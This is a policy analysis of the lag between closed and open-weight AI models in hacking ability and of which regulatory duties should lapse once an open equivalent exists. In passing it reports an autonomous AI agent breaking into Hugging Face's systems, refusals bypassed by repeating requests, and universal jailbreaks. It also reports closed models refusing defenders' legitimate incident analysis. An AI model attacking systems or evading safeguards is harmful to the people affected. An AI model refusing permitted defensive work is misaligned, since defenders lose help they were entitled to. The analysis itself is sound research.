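The administration considered sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, then backed off. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* says it turned instead to making American models more competitive. Its voluntary review framework also explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In Congress, a House bill and a draft defence act would keep Chinese models out of government systems. The defence act would also cover models fine-tuned or distilled from Chinese ones.

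These limits on use would do little to lengthen a closed model's window. A criminal abroad can still download the weights, and Kimi K3 remains just as available to attackers if a federal agency stops using it. The lag grows only if governments or companies slow the production or publication of open models.

Chinese laboratories had been getting round export controls by renting American chips in other countries. Under a Commerce Department rule that came into force on 19 November, anyone who supplies such chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips (KIberblick, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, 2026). The same article cites a report that chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

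### Will the lag shrink, hold or grow?

The case for a shrinking lag rests mostly on trends, such as the halving of catch-up times that SemiAnalysis reports. Mozilla found that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. The best closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model could. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But the gap would grow if the doubling time for closed models fell below 3.9 months, and an earlier extrapolation to zero lag by December 2026 has already failed. Stronger evidence would be a series of open releases with progressively shorter lags on private tests and long tasks, where open models have been weakest.

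Lambert expects open models to stay in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new kinds of valuable work possible. In Interconnects, he bets that a popular index makes open models look closer than they are. Epoch AI's reading of the past also supports a steady lag. It tentatively guesses that the capability gap has hardly changed because the compute gap has hardly changed. The formula also gives a constant lag as long as the compute ratio and the rates stay constant. If the lag is steady, open models should match each new closed leader after a similar wait, even when that leader was an unusually large advance.

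More recent developments give reason to expect the lag to grow. American companies are building data centres on a scale that Chinese companies cannot match under export controls, and closed laboratories can use their best models to speed up their own research. Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI identifies as Z.AI's chief executive, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. People familiar with Moonshot expect the time between its major releases to increase from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which would delay Kimi K4 to about the middle of 2027.

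In the simple model, such a loss would lengthen the lag considerably. If open developers' compute stopped growing while closed developers' compute still tripled every year, the earlier five-month lag, which includes distillation, would grow to 10 months for a closed model released when the growth stopped and 22 months for one released a year later. A complete freeze is unlikely, because Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, while Z.AI has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips.

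The next few months will test the argument that the lag will grow. If no open model better than Kimi K3.1 Pro appears before July 2027, the lag will have grown from about three months to about ten. If GLM-5.5 arrives on time and is close to the frontier, that would be evidence that the new obstacles matter less than their supporters hope.

The lag in general ability looks more likely to grow than shrink in the first half of 2027, because the safeguards and the chip rule both delay the large new models that open developers need. The same may not be true of hacking, because GLM-5.3 made its jump without a new base model, and anyone with enough hardware can now train Kimi K3's published weights further, whatever happens to Kimi K4.

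## What closed release protects before and after a comparable open model arrives

If open developers eventually match every closed model, closed release can only delay the spread of a dangerous capability. Whether the delay helps depends on who has to wait. The delay also affects a hospital that cannot use a new model to find security flaws in its own software, and a criminal group may find a substitute for that model before the hospital does.

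### A model of who waits

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares these waits mathematically. In its scenario, a laboratory keeps private the weights of a model that is useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, then look for a substitute, and so do the many independent maintainers and organisations that defend software without special access to the model. The paper also includes opportunistic attackers, who have few ways of finding a substitute and mostly act when access is easy.

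Any substitute for a closed model, including a comparable open model, has to be adequate for a particular use. Instead of using an open model, adversaries could steal the closed model's weights, distil the model, buy access through intermediaries or build their own.

Commey assumes that group $i$ finds a substitute at a constant rate of $\lambda_i$ a year, so a group that has already waited ten months is no closer to finding one than it was on the first day. The chance that the group has a substitute after $t$ years is

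$$1 - e^{-\lambda_i t},$$

and its average wait is $1/\lambda_i$ years. Where a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 12.6 and 17.1 months. Commey chose these rates as illustrations and did not estimate them from data.

| Time since the closed model's release | Chance that adversaries have a substitute | Chance that defenders have a substitute | Difference |
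|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 27.1% | 20.8% | 6.3 points |
| 7 months | 42.5% | 33.5% | 9.0 points |
| 12 months | 61.3% | 50.3% | 11.0 points |

AISI puts the cyber lag at four to seven months. At these rates, adversaries would probably still be waiting after seven months but probably not after twelve, when defenders would have about an even chance of having a substitute.

Access is worth more the sooner it comes, so Commey discounts the future at a rate $\rho$ of 0.35 a year. Access that starts at time $T$ and never ends is then worth $e^{-\rho T}/\rho$ discounted years. Averaging over all the possible values of $T$ gives the group's discounted access:

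$$A_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\rho(\lambda_i + \rho)}.$$

This comes to 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, a difference of about two months. Because $A_i$ always rises with $\lambda_i$, adversaries get more access than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster, whatever the discount rate. Publishing the weights on the first day would remove this advantage by giving both groups access immediately.

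Restriction may still be better than publishing the weights. If the weights were public from the start, each group would have 2.86 discounted years of access, so restriction takes away 0.77 years from adversaries and 0.95 from defenders. If only these two groups mattered, restriction would be worthwhile as long as a year of access for adversaries did at least 1.24 times as much harm as a year of access for defenders prevented. In general, the break-even ratio is $(\lambda_S + \rho)/(\lambda_D + \rho)$, where $S$ stands for sophisticated adversaries and $D$ for defenders.

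Nobody has measured the real ratio, and there are arguments on both sides. An attacker needs only one weak point, while defenders have to check and install every patch. But one good patch to a popular program can protect millions of people.

The answer also depends on how far ahead the regulator looks. Immediate publication raises a group's chance of having access at time $t$ to 100%, so it adds

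$$q_i e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

to the group's expected capability, where $q_i$ is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's baseline makes the model slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With those values, publication adds more to adversaries at any date up to about seven months ahead, and more to defenders after that. Two regulators who agree on every number could still disagree about publication if one worries about this winter and the other about the next two years.

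Opportunistic attackers gain nearly the full usefulness of the model at either date because they have almost no other way to get it. Closed release therefore protects most against unskilled attackers, as long as nobody else publishes an equivalent model.

Defenders may have to wait even if they can pay for a closed model. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Its response team tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but they refused requests that contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis, which covered more than 17,000 recorded events, with a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The incident shows that safeguards against attackers can also block defenders while they are responding to an attack. Commey points out, however, that this was not a controlled comparison and that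 open weights would not necessarily have prevented the break-in.

### Giving defenders a head start

A laboratory can shorten the wait for some defenders by letting them use the model first. This early period creates a real head start only if the chosen defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before general release. Suppose they do so at a rate of $\mu$ a year and the period lasts $\tau$ years. Their chance of success is

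$$\frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda_S}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda_S)\tau}\right).$$

In the baseline, $\mu$ is 2.5, so defenders take 4.8 months on average. Their chance of success is 50% with a four-month period, 63% with seven months and 70% with a year. Lengthening the period further cannot raise it above 72%, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise the four-month figure to 72%, more than tripling the period would.

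Commey then compares a defenders-first period with permanent restriction, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with minimal safeguards. With the baseline values, a defenders-first period of 1.72 years is the best choice, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. That length is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so it is not a recommendation.

Publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of 2,048 combinations of values, a defenders-first period in 31.3%, permanent restriction in 18.3% and publication with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages are not the probabilities that each policy is right, and they depend heavily on the range of values Commey allowed. Permanent restriction came out best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

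### Why a measured lag is different from these waits

The measured cyber lag covers only the time until a comparable open model arrives, so it is a poor input for Commey's formulas. Adversaries may get a substitute earlier by stealing a model or using somebody else's account, and another closed model may also be good enough. GPT-5.5, for example, matched Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level tasks within weeks.

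A group may also wait longer than the published lag for a substitute it can use. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips linked together, so a small hospital could download the weights in July 2026 but be unable to run them itself. Commey suggests recording four dates for each model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and the day each group could actually use it. Published lags rarely include the time between the publication of the weights and the day a group could use the model.

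An open release also reaches adversaries and defenders on the same day, whereas Commey's model has each group find its substitute independently. Even within that model, open releases could shrink the adversaries' advantage. If the baseline rates covered only private routes and open releases added a rate of 2.4 a year for both groups (an average wait of five months), that advantage would fall from about two months of discounted access to about a week. An unequal wait therefore matters most when there are no good open models, and a short lag between closed and open models limits both the harm and the benefit of restriction.

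Commey's formula unrealistically assumes a constant rate, giving adversaries a 7.6% chance of finding an open substitute in the first month and the same chance in every later month that they are still waiting. Training a rival model takes months, so a substitute is very unlikely in the first few weeks, and the chance jumps to 100% when a developer publishes one.

In the model, access is also all or nothing. In practice, a substitute can be good at one part of an attack and poor at another. GLM-5.3, for example, found flaws about as well as Mythos 5 but exploited fewer of them. Commey leaves out leaks from the chosen defenders and patches that do not work, both of which would make a head start less valuable. Commey also leaves out substitutes that other defenders find during the head start, and that omission makes the head start look less useful than it is.

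### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

In 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders first access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. About 50 organisations got access on 7 April, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page. Anthropic added about 150 more on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

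Anthropic also held Mythos Preview back because, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. About nine weeks after the launch, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). Fable 5 blocks cyber work that could serve either attack or defence, so its release did not give the public Mythos Preview's hacking skills.

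The large partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with over five times its usual number of patches.

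These figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and outsiders cannot check most of them. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), outsiders can see only the open-source part of the project. When Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes its own software, Anthropic's public count does not include the fix.

Progress on open-source software was much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, which had patched 97, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message Coopersmith (2026) sent to a security mailing list. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, which had patched 629, according to Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws had tripled.

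A harsher account from the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, and only 15 of those were new since September. The ledger probably misses many fixes, since Anthropic updates it in occasional batches and VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic. The dashboard's 629 is the better estimate, but either number is small compared with the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found.

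Most of those possible flaws never reached a maintainer. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them by November and confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 after this review. It sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers without the same check. Rejecting false reports also leaves maintainers less time for patches. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor (Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

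Anthropic wrote in May that a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average, but by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs it had reported. An average over completed patches leaves out the slow ones. Similarly, an average of the time open models took to match closed ones leaves out the closed models that no open model has matched yet.

The dashboard provides a rough check on patching speed. Even if all 629 patches in November fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers had dealt with at most 39% of those 1,596 reports after more than five months. In Commey's terms, that is a rate of at most about 1.1 a year, compared with the baseline of 2.5. At that rate, the chance of protection arriving in time during a five-month period falls from 55% to 31%. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because some reports were false alarms and Anthropic misses some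 patches. But a patch protects nobody until people install it, and the dashboard does not measure installation.

The clearest comparison is with GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Z.AI published its weights in late August, less than five months after Project Glasswing began. If open-source patches arrived at an even pace between May and November, maintainers had released about 400 by late August. Maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public, so one round of reporting and patching can take up most of a gap that short. Anthropic plans to cut the 90-day period to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

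The head start was therefore long enough for companies with their own engineers, such as Mozilla, but too short for most of the volunteers who maintain open-source software. More people would have helped the volunteers more than extra time. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion, because on 21 August it set up a $35 million fund of credits for groups that help secure open-source projects. By October it had also merged Glasswing with another programme for vetted defenders. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still saw repair as the bottleneck.

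It is harder to tell how much harm the early fixes prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. That may be because the flaws were of little use to attackers or because the patches came in time.

A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in late October became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treated it as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, though he also thought the strain on emergency responders might be a sign that the system was working. The wave came about two months after GLM-5.3's weights were released, but the timing alone does not show that open models caused it, because defenders with closed models were also looking for flaws.

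### What is left when a comparable open model is available

A critic of lighter rules for closed models can argue that closed release protects nothing once anyone can download an equivalent model. In the notation introduced earlier, the benefit $B(A + o)$ of keeping a model $m$ closed when an open model $o$ is available would then be zero.

Commey works out a related case, in which a hostile state already has a substitute. If the laboratory now publishes its model with safeguards, the change in welfare is

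$$\frac{\Delta b + \Delta h_D - \Delta m}{\rho} - \Delta I.$$

Here $\Delta h_D$ is the yearly harm that newly equipped defenders prevent, $\Delta b$ is the yearly change in other benefits, $\Delta m$ is the added yearly misuse by opportunists, and $\Delta I$ is the added one-time loss from an irreversible release. The state's own capability does not appear because it is the same whether or not the laboratory publishes. Restriction can still be right if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse.

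A public open model changes more than this, because opportunists and defenders can use it too. Once $o$ is public, publishing $m$ would add little misuse and little protection, so the critic is nearly right about everyone who can run $o$. Any remaining benefit of keeping $m$ closed must come from a difference between using $o$ and using a published copy of $m$, or from some other advantage of keeping control of $m$.

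The difference can be large if $o$ matches $m$ in general but not at the dangerous task. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for the closed Claude Opus 5.5. But Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from the model's training to reduce its hacking ability, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). So the release of K3.1 Pro did not by itself remove the reason to keep a strong hacking model closed. The effect of removing the data may be temporary, because anyone with enough computing power can train the published weights on the missing data.

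Downloading an open model is easy, but unskilled users may struggle to get it to do something difficult. Japan's AI Safety Institute badly underestimated GLM-5.3 until it corrected its settings, and an amateur might have given up. This kind of difficulty disappears for everyone once a competent person shares a working version.

Built-in refusals give less protection. In the baseline, Commey assumes that the safeguards on published weights deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. That looks optimistic for hacking. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's test tasks, AISI got around the refusals by repeating the request a few times, which takes no skill.

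The difficulty of using an open model is also a weak reason to keep $m$ closed, since an amateur faces that difficulty with $o$ whether or not the developer publishes $m$. Closed release adds protection only if a published $m$ would be easier to use than $o$, as it might be if it were much smaller or worked well without special settings. If the two are equally easy to use, the critic's claim holds.

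Kimi K3 runs on 64 chips, which most individuals cannot afford for private use. If the only open model comparable to a closed model $m$ is that large, and $m$ would run on much cheaper equipment, keeping $m$ closed still protects against attackers who cannot afford to run the open one.

The number of chips needed to run a large open model offers real protection, but it tends not to last. About a month after Moonshot published K3, Z.AI published the much smaller GLM-5.3, which was better at writing exploits. The number of chips also hardly matters to anyone willing to rent time on an open model from a hosting company. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 or V4 Pro would cost less than $50 at the developers' advertised prices.

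Renting hardware brings back some control, because a hosting company can monitor its customers and close their accounts. But the developer of $m$ can't stop a banned customer from going to another company, or an attacker with enough money from buying the hardware.

Some users will stay with the closed service after an equivalent open model is available, because it is convenient or they prefer its tools, as SemiAnalysis staff did with Fable 5 after Kimi K3 came out. The developer can still monitor these customers for misuse, ban some of them and give evidence to investigators.

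The customers who leave are likely to include the most dangerous ones. A careful attacker has a strong reason to avoid a service that keeps records, and a comparable open model makes leaving easy. Monitoring would then mostly catch careless, impulsive or inexperienced people. Catching them has some value because they can still do harm, but a regulator should not assume that a drop in detected misuse means less misuse overall, since serious attackers may have moved to private machines.

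In Commey's baseline, opportunistic misuse under restricted access is only 4% of what would follow publication with minimal safeguards. That figure does not apply once a comparable open model exists, because people turned away by the closed service could use the open model instead. How many would switch is unknown, and the value of monitoring depends largely on that number. Developers could help estimate it by checking whether banned users try to return or disappear.

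**Control over the next model.** The strongest reply to the critic concerns the successor to $m$. By the time an open model matches $m$, the developer of $m$ has often released a better model. Keeping that model's weights private starts another delay before a comparable open model arrives, whatever has happened to $m$.

Keeping weights private also lets the developer choose how much of a new capability to sell. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer never instructs the model directly, so it is much harder to ask for an attack. A developer could not enforce that arrangement once people had downloaded the weights.

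Old weights can also be used to build later models. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, and anyone else with enough computing power could do the same with K3's published weights. Keeping $m$ private denies rivals and attackers a starting point for a stronger model. But they could also start from a comparable open model, so withholding $m$ helps only if $m$ is better or cheaper to build on.

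Most of this protection therefore comes from keeping the newer model closed. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3, Mythos Preview had almost no lead left in writing exploits, but Mythos 5 was still well ahead. Keeping Mythos 5 private still denied attackers a level of exploit-writing ability that they could not get from any model they could download.

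## What should lapse when a comparable open model arrives

Closed release may still protect a developer's newest model, but the regulator must decide how to treat an older model once an open one has matched it. If the older model has a reduced designation, the regulator can end the reduction, which gives the developer more duties. It can end the whole designation, which leaves the developer with none, or it can change nothing. Saying only that the rules should "expire" leaves it unclear whether the developer would have more duties or none.

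Suppose a full designation carries five duties, and a regulator waived two of them for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 because Anthropic kept the weights private. In June, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. Anthropic's duties for Opus 4.6 would then be as follows.

| Duty | February to June | If the reduction ends | If the designation ends | If nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
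| Securing the weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Monitoring for misuse | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside testing before release | Waived | Yes | No | Waived |
| Reporting incidents | Waived | Yes | No | Waived |
| Controls on internal use | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

### Ending the reduction

The argument for full duties is that the waiver has lost its justification:

1. The regulator waived some duties because closed release kept a dangerous capability away from people who would misuse it.
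2. A comparable open model gives those people the capability anyway.
3. A waiver should end when the reason for it has gone.
4. So the closed developer should take on the full duties.

But the developer gets more duties just when its model adds the least risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the tools already available carry a risk of 10. Releasing a model in closed form raises the total to 12, while publishing its weights would have raised it to 30. Closed release avoids 18 units of risk, and the closed model adds 2. Another developer then publishes an equivalent open model, and the total rises to 31. It would have been 30 without the closed model, so the closed model now adds only 1, and publishing its weights as well would add nothing more. A regulator who thought light duties were enough when the model added 2 would be imposing full duties now that it adds 1.

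The waiver depended on a difference between closed and open release. Once that difference is gone, the regulator has a reason to treat the two kinds of model alike, but the argument still lacks a reason to choose between full and light duties for both.

Supporters of full duties can reply that the total risk also matters, and it has risen from 12 to 31. A duty is worth imposing if it lowers that total or helps people respond to it, however little the model itself adds. For example, reports about how people misuse $m$ become more useful when many others can run $o$ unobserved. But this reply justifies only the duties that still achieve something, not bringing back the whole package. By June, for instance, it was too late to test Opus 4.6 before release.

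The rule would also let one company raise another's costs. Z.AI would have given Anthropic two new duties by publishing GLM-5.2, and Anthropic could not have prevented it.

### Ending the designation

The argument for dropping all the duties starts from marginal risk:

1. The duties exist to prevent the risk that a model adds.
2. Once a comparable open model is public, the closed model adds almost none.
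3. Duties that prevent no risk cost money and achieve nothing.
4. So the designation should end.

Tse and colleagues reason similarly about open releases. They argue that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, and they recommend lighter checks for releases well below the closed frontier.

However, their comparison includes closed models, so the two arguments together can become circular. An open developer can say that its model adds little because a closed model can already do the same things. The closed developer can then say that its model adds little because anyone can download the open one. Each comparison may be accurate when it is made, but the capability has moved from a monitored service to a model that anyone can run, and neither developer has any duties left.

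Small increases can also add up without any circle. Suppose a regulator drops the duties for any model that adds less than 5% to the existing risk, and each new model adds 4%. Ten releases would raise the total risk by 48%, and 20 would more than double it, although each stays below the 5% threshold. At their recent pace, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would make 20 releases in less than three years.

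If a comparable open model ended the designation, an open developer with weak safeguards could also free a more careful closed developer from its duties. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

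Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one company paused to improve safety while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic gives this as a reason not to commit to restrictions alone. It is at least as good a reason not to write a law that ends every developer's duties after one careless release.

The rule could even reward a careless release. A company whose closed model has an expensive designation could escape the duties on that model by publishing the weights of another one just good enough to count as comparable.

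One remedy for accumulation is to compare every model with the tools available at a fixed date, so that a rival's release does not make a model count as less dangerous. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with Californian and EU law, similarly measures help with known biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021.

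The lowest tier for hacking in OpenAI's document has no such date. It covers help equivalent to "publicly available resources", which now include GLM-5.3. But the higher tiers list specific abilities, so a strong hacking model would still belong in one of them.

With a fixed date, though, the duties might never end, because almost every future model will be far better than the tools of 2021. A regulator can use the fixed comparison to decide whether a capability is still dangerous enough to need a designation, and the comparison with today's tools to decide whether a particular duty on a particular model would help.

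The best argument for ending the designation is that duties on a closed model cannot undo an open release. If many small steps have added up to a large risk, most of that risk now comes from open models, which nobody can withdraw, and monitoring Opus 4.6 more closely does not make GLM-5.2 any safer. On this view, a regulator worried about small steps adding up should act before the weights become public.

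This argument holds for people who can use the open model instead, but it doesn't justify ending the whole designation, because a designation usually covers more than one danger. GLM-5.2 would have been a reason to drop some duties concerning short hacking tasks, but not duties concerning long attacks or pathogens.

### Changing nothing

Those who would leave the rules alone can argue as follows:

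1. A designation depends on what a model can do, and a reduction depends on the controls that its developer keeps.
2. Another company's release changes neither.
3. Rules should change only when the facts they depend on change.
4. So the designation and the reduction should both stay.

Under this option, companies know their duties in advance, and the regulator does not have to decide whether two models are comparable, which is easy to get wrong. The weak point is the first premise. The regulator granted the reduction because of what the controls achieve, and they achieve less when the people they stop can use a comparable open model instead.

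Closed developers have the opposite complaint, that they would carry a burden while equivalent open models circulate freely. This worry has some basis, since the American voluntary review reportedly covers some closed models and no open ones. A company could be paying to monitor its customers while a competitor gives away the same capability with no duties.

Defenders of the existing rules can answer that a company's model can still do harm even if a rival is free of those rules. They can also point out that a model with a reduced designation already gets lighter treatment. If the unequal burden is the problem, the regulator could impose duties on open developers too, as MacCarthy and Amodei both suggest for testing.

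The answer is convincing for duties that prevent harm from the closed model itself, but much less so for duties that no longer prevent anything. A new law for open developers would not help with weights already public, and a national regulator may have little power over a developer abroad.

### What companies' own frameworks allow

Several AI companies have already had to decide what to do if a less careful rival catches up. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers that have published safety policies. The policies from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind address this problem in different ways.

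OpenAI's rule is the closest to a lapse. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) lets the company lower the safeguards it requires in one area of capability if another frontier developer releases a system with dangerous capability in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm such a release. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

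Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, stressed the conditions. They are sensible, but two of them are weak when the rival is an open-weight model. Almost any hosted service with monitoring is more protective than weights that anyone can retrain, so the promise to remain more protective than the rival sets a very low minimum. And if OpenAI compares each change only with the risk on that day, it could reduce its safeguards in many small steps without ever finding a meaningful increase in risk.

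The clause also does not distinguish safeguards against outside users from safeguards against the model itself. As worded, it could allow a rival's careless release to justify weaker protection against an OpenAI model that misbehaves. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, but a regulator copying the clause should explicitly rule out this outcome.

OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical" capability. But when it rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, its *Path to Astra* still linked to that version.

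Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Its current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone. The first group includes its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. A careless rival therefore gives Anthropic a reason to go ahead without the stricter measures, whereas under OpenAI's clause it could be a reason to remove safeguards already in use.

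If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, it has to publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how that affected the decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the chief executive cannot approve the assessment without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company. Anthropic also has to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small. This is a useful safeguard against small contributions adding up, because it keeps the total visible after the company has decided that its own share is acceptable.

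Anthropic has committed that, if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying for this reason if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A competitor's closed model could eliminate that lead, so the commitment could end before anyone publishes the weights of a comparable model.

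People disagree about how much the February change matters. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary written by someone at Anthropic in a personal capacity, points out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* favors honesty about constraints over promises a company would not keep, but warns that others may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, Anthropic could later cite those weaker commitments as evidence about its competitors, which is the accumulation problem again.

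Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, last revised in April 2026, states more generally that some safeguards protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This supports common rules as much as it supports relaxing anyone's safeguards, and the passage does not itself permit Google DeepMind to lower its own.

### The duties one by one

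Whether a duty still serves a purpose depends on which harm it prevents and whether the person who would cause that harm can use the open model instead.

**Securing the weights** protects a model against theft and secret tampering. Theft matters much less once the thief could download something equally good. Anthropic already reasons this way about other companies. Under its recommendations for the most capable models, developers bound by the same credible safety rules need not count as threats to each other's weights. But an open equivalent doesn't protect the closed model's customers from sabotage of the version they use, so the duty to prevent tampering should last as long as people depend on the model.

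Even the duty to keep the weights secret should end only when an open model matches the closed one for every dangerous use. In June 2026, a thief could still have wanted Opus 4.6 for long attacks. The developer also needs to protect its newer models, which are often on the same computers. When OpenAI concluded in August that Astra might have critical hacking skills, it strengthened the encryption and other protection of the model's weights before release (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)).

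**Monitoring for misuse** stops fewer attacks once careful attackers have switched to the open model, but it may become more useful as a source of information. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers study abuse of comparable hosted models to infer how people misuse downloaded ones.

A regulator could therefore keep the duty to log and investigate misuse while relaxing the duty to block requests that an open model would answer. Blocking such a request no longer keeps the answer from an attacker who has the open model, and it can still obstruct a defender, as Hugging Face found during its break-in. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards on many topics, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Closed developers can patch these, but a patch also achieves less if it only guards abilities that the open model has too. The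 duty to block should stay for everything the open model cannot do, and probably for unskilled users too if they do find the open model hard to use.

**Testing before release** serves no purpose once a model is out, and anyone can test the open equivalent directly to see what it can do. But the regulator needs reliable test results for the closed model to decide whether the open one is comparable. A reduced designation that waived outside testing could leave the regulator with only the developer's own figures.

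New features can also bring the duty back. OpenAI treats fine-tuning access and significant new features as possible reasons to reassess an existing model. An open model that matched Opus 4.6 in June would not necessarily still match it after Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 better tools. Testing keeps its full value for the developer's next model, which no open model has matched.

**Incident reporting** keeps almost all of its value. An accident or attack involving the closed model is a warning to everyone running a similar one, and people running an open model privately are unlikely to report their own incidents. The duty also adds fairly little work for a company that already investigates serious incidents. Closed release was never a good reason to waive it, because a closed developer can see more of what goes wrong than an open one can, which makes its reports more valuable.

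**Controls on internal use** limit what employees and the developer's own AI systems can do with a model inside the company. The arrival of a comparable open model doesn't affect these controls, for reasons that also apply to part of the testing and reporting duties.

For Opus 4.6, a sensible regulator in June 2026 would have brought back incident reporting and continued to require that the weights be kept secure. It could have let Anthropic relax its blocking of short hacking tasks that anyone could do with GLM-5.2, and it should have required outside testing of Anthropic's next model. This is closer to ending the reduction than to ending the designation, but it would spare the developer any duty that the open model had made pointless.

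### Risks that do not depend on outside users

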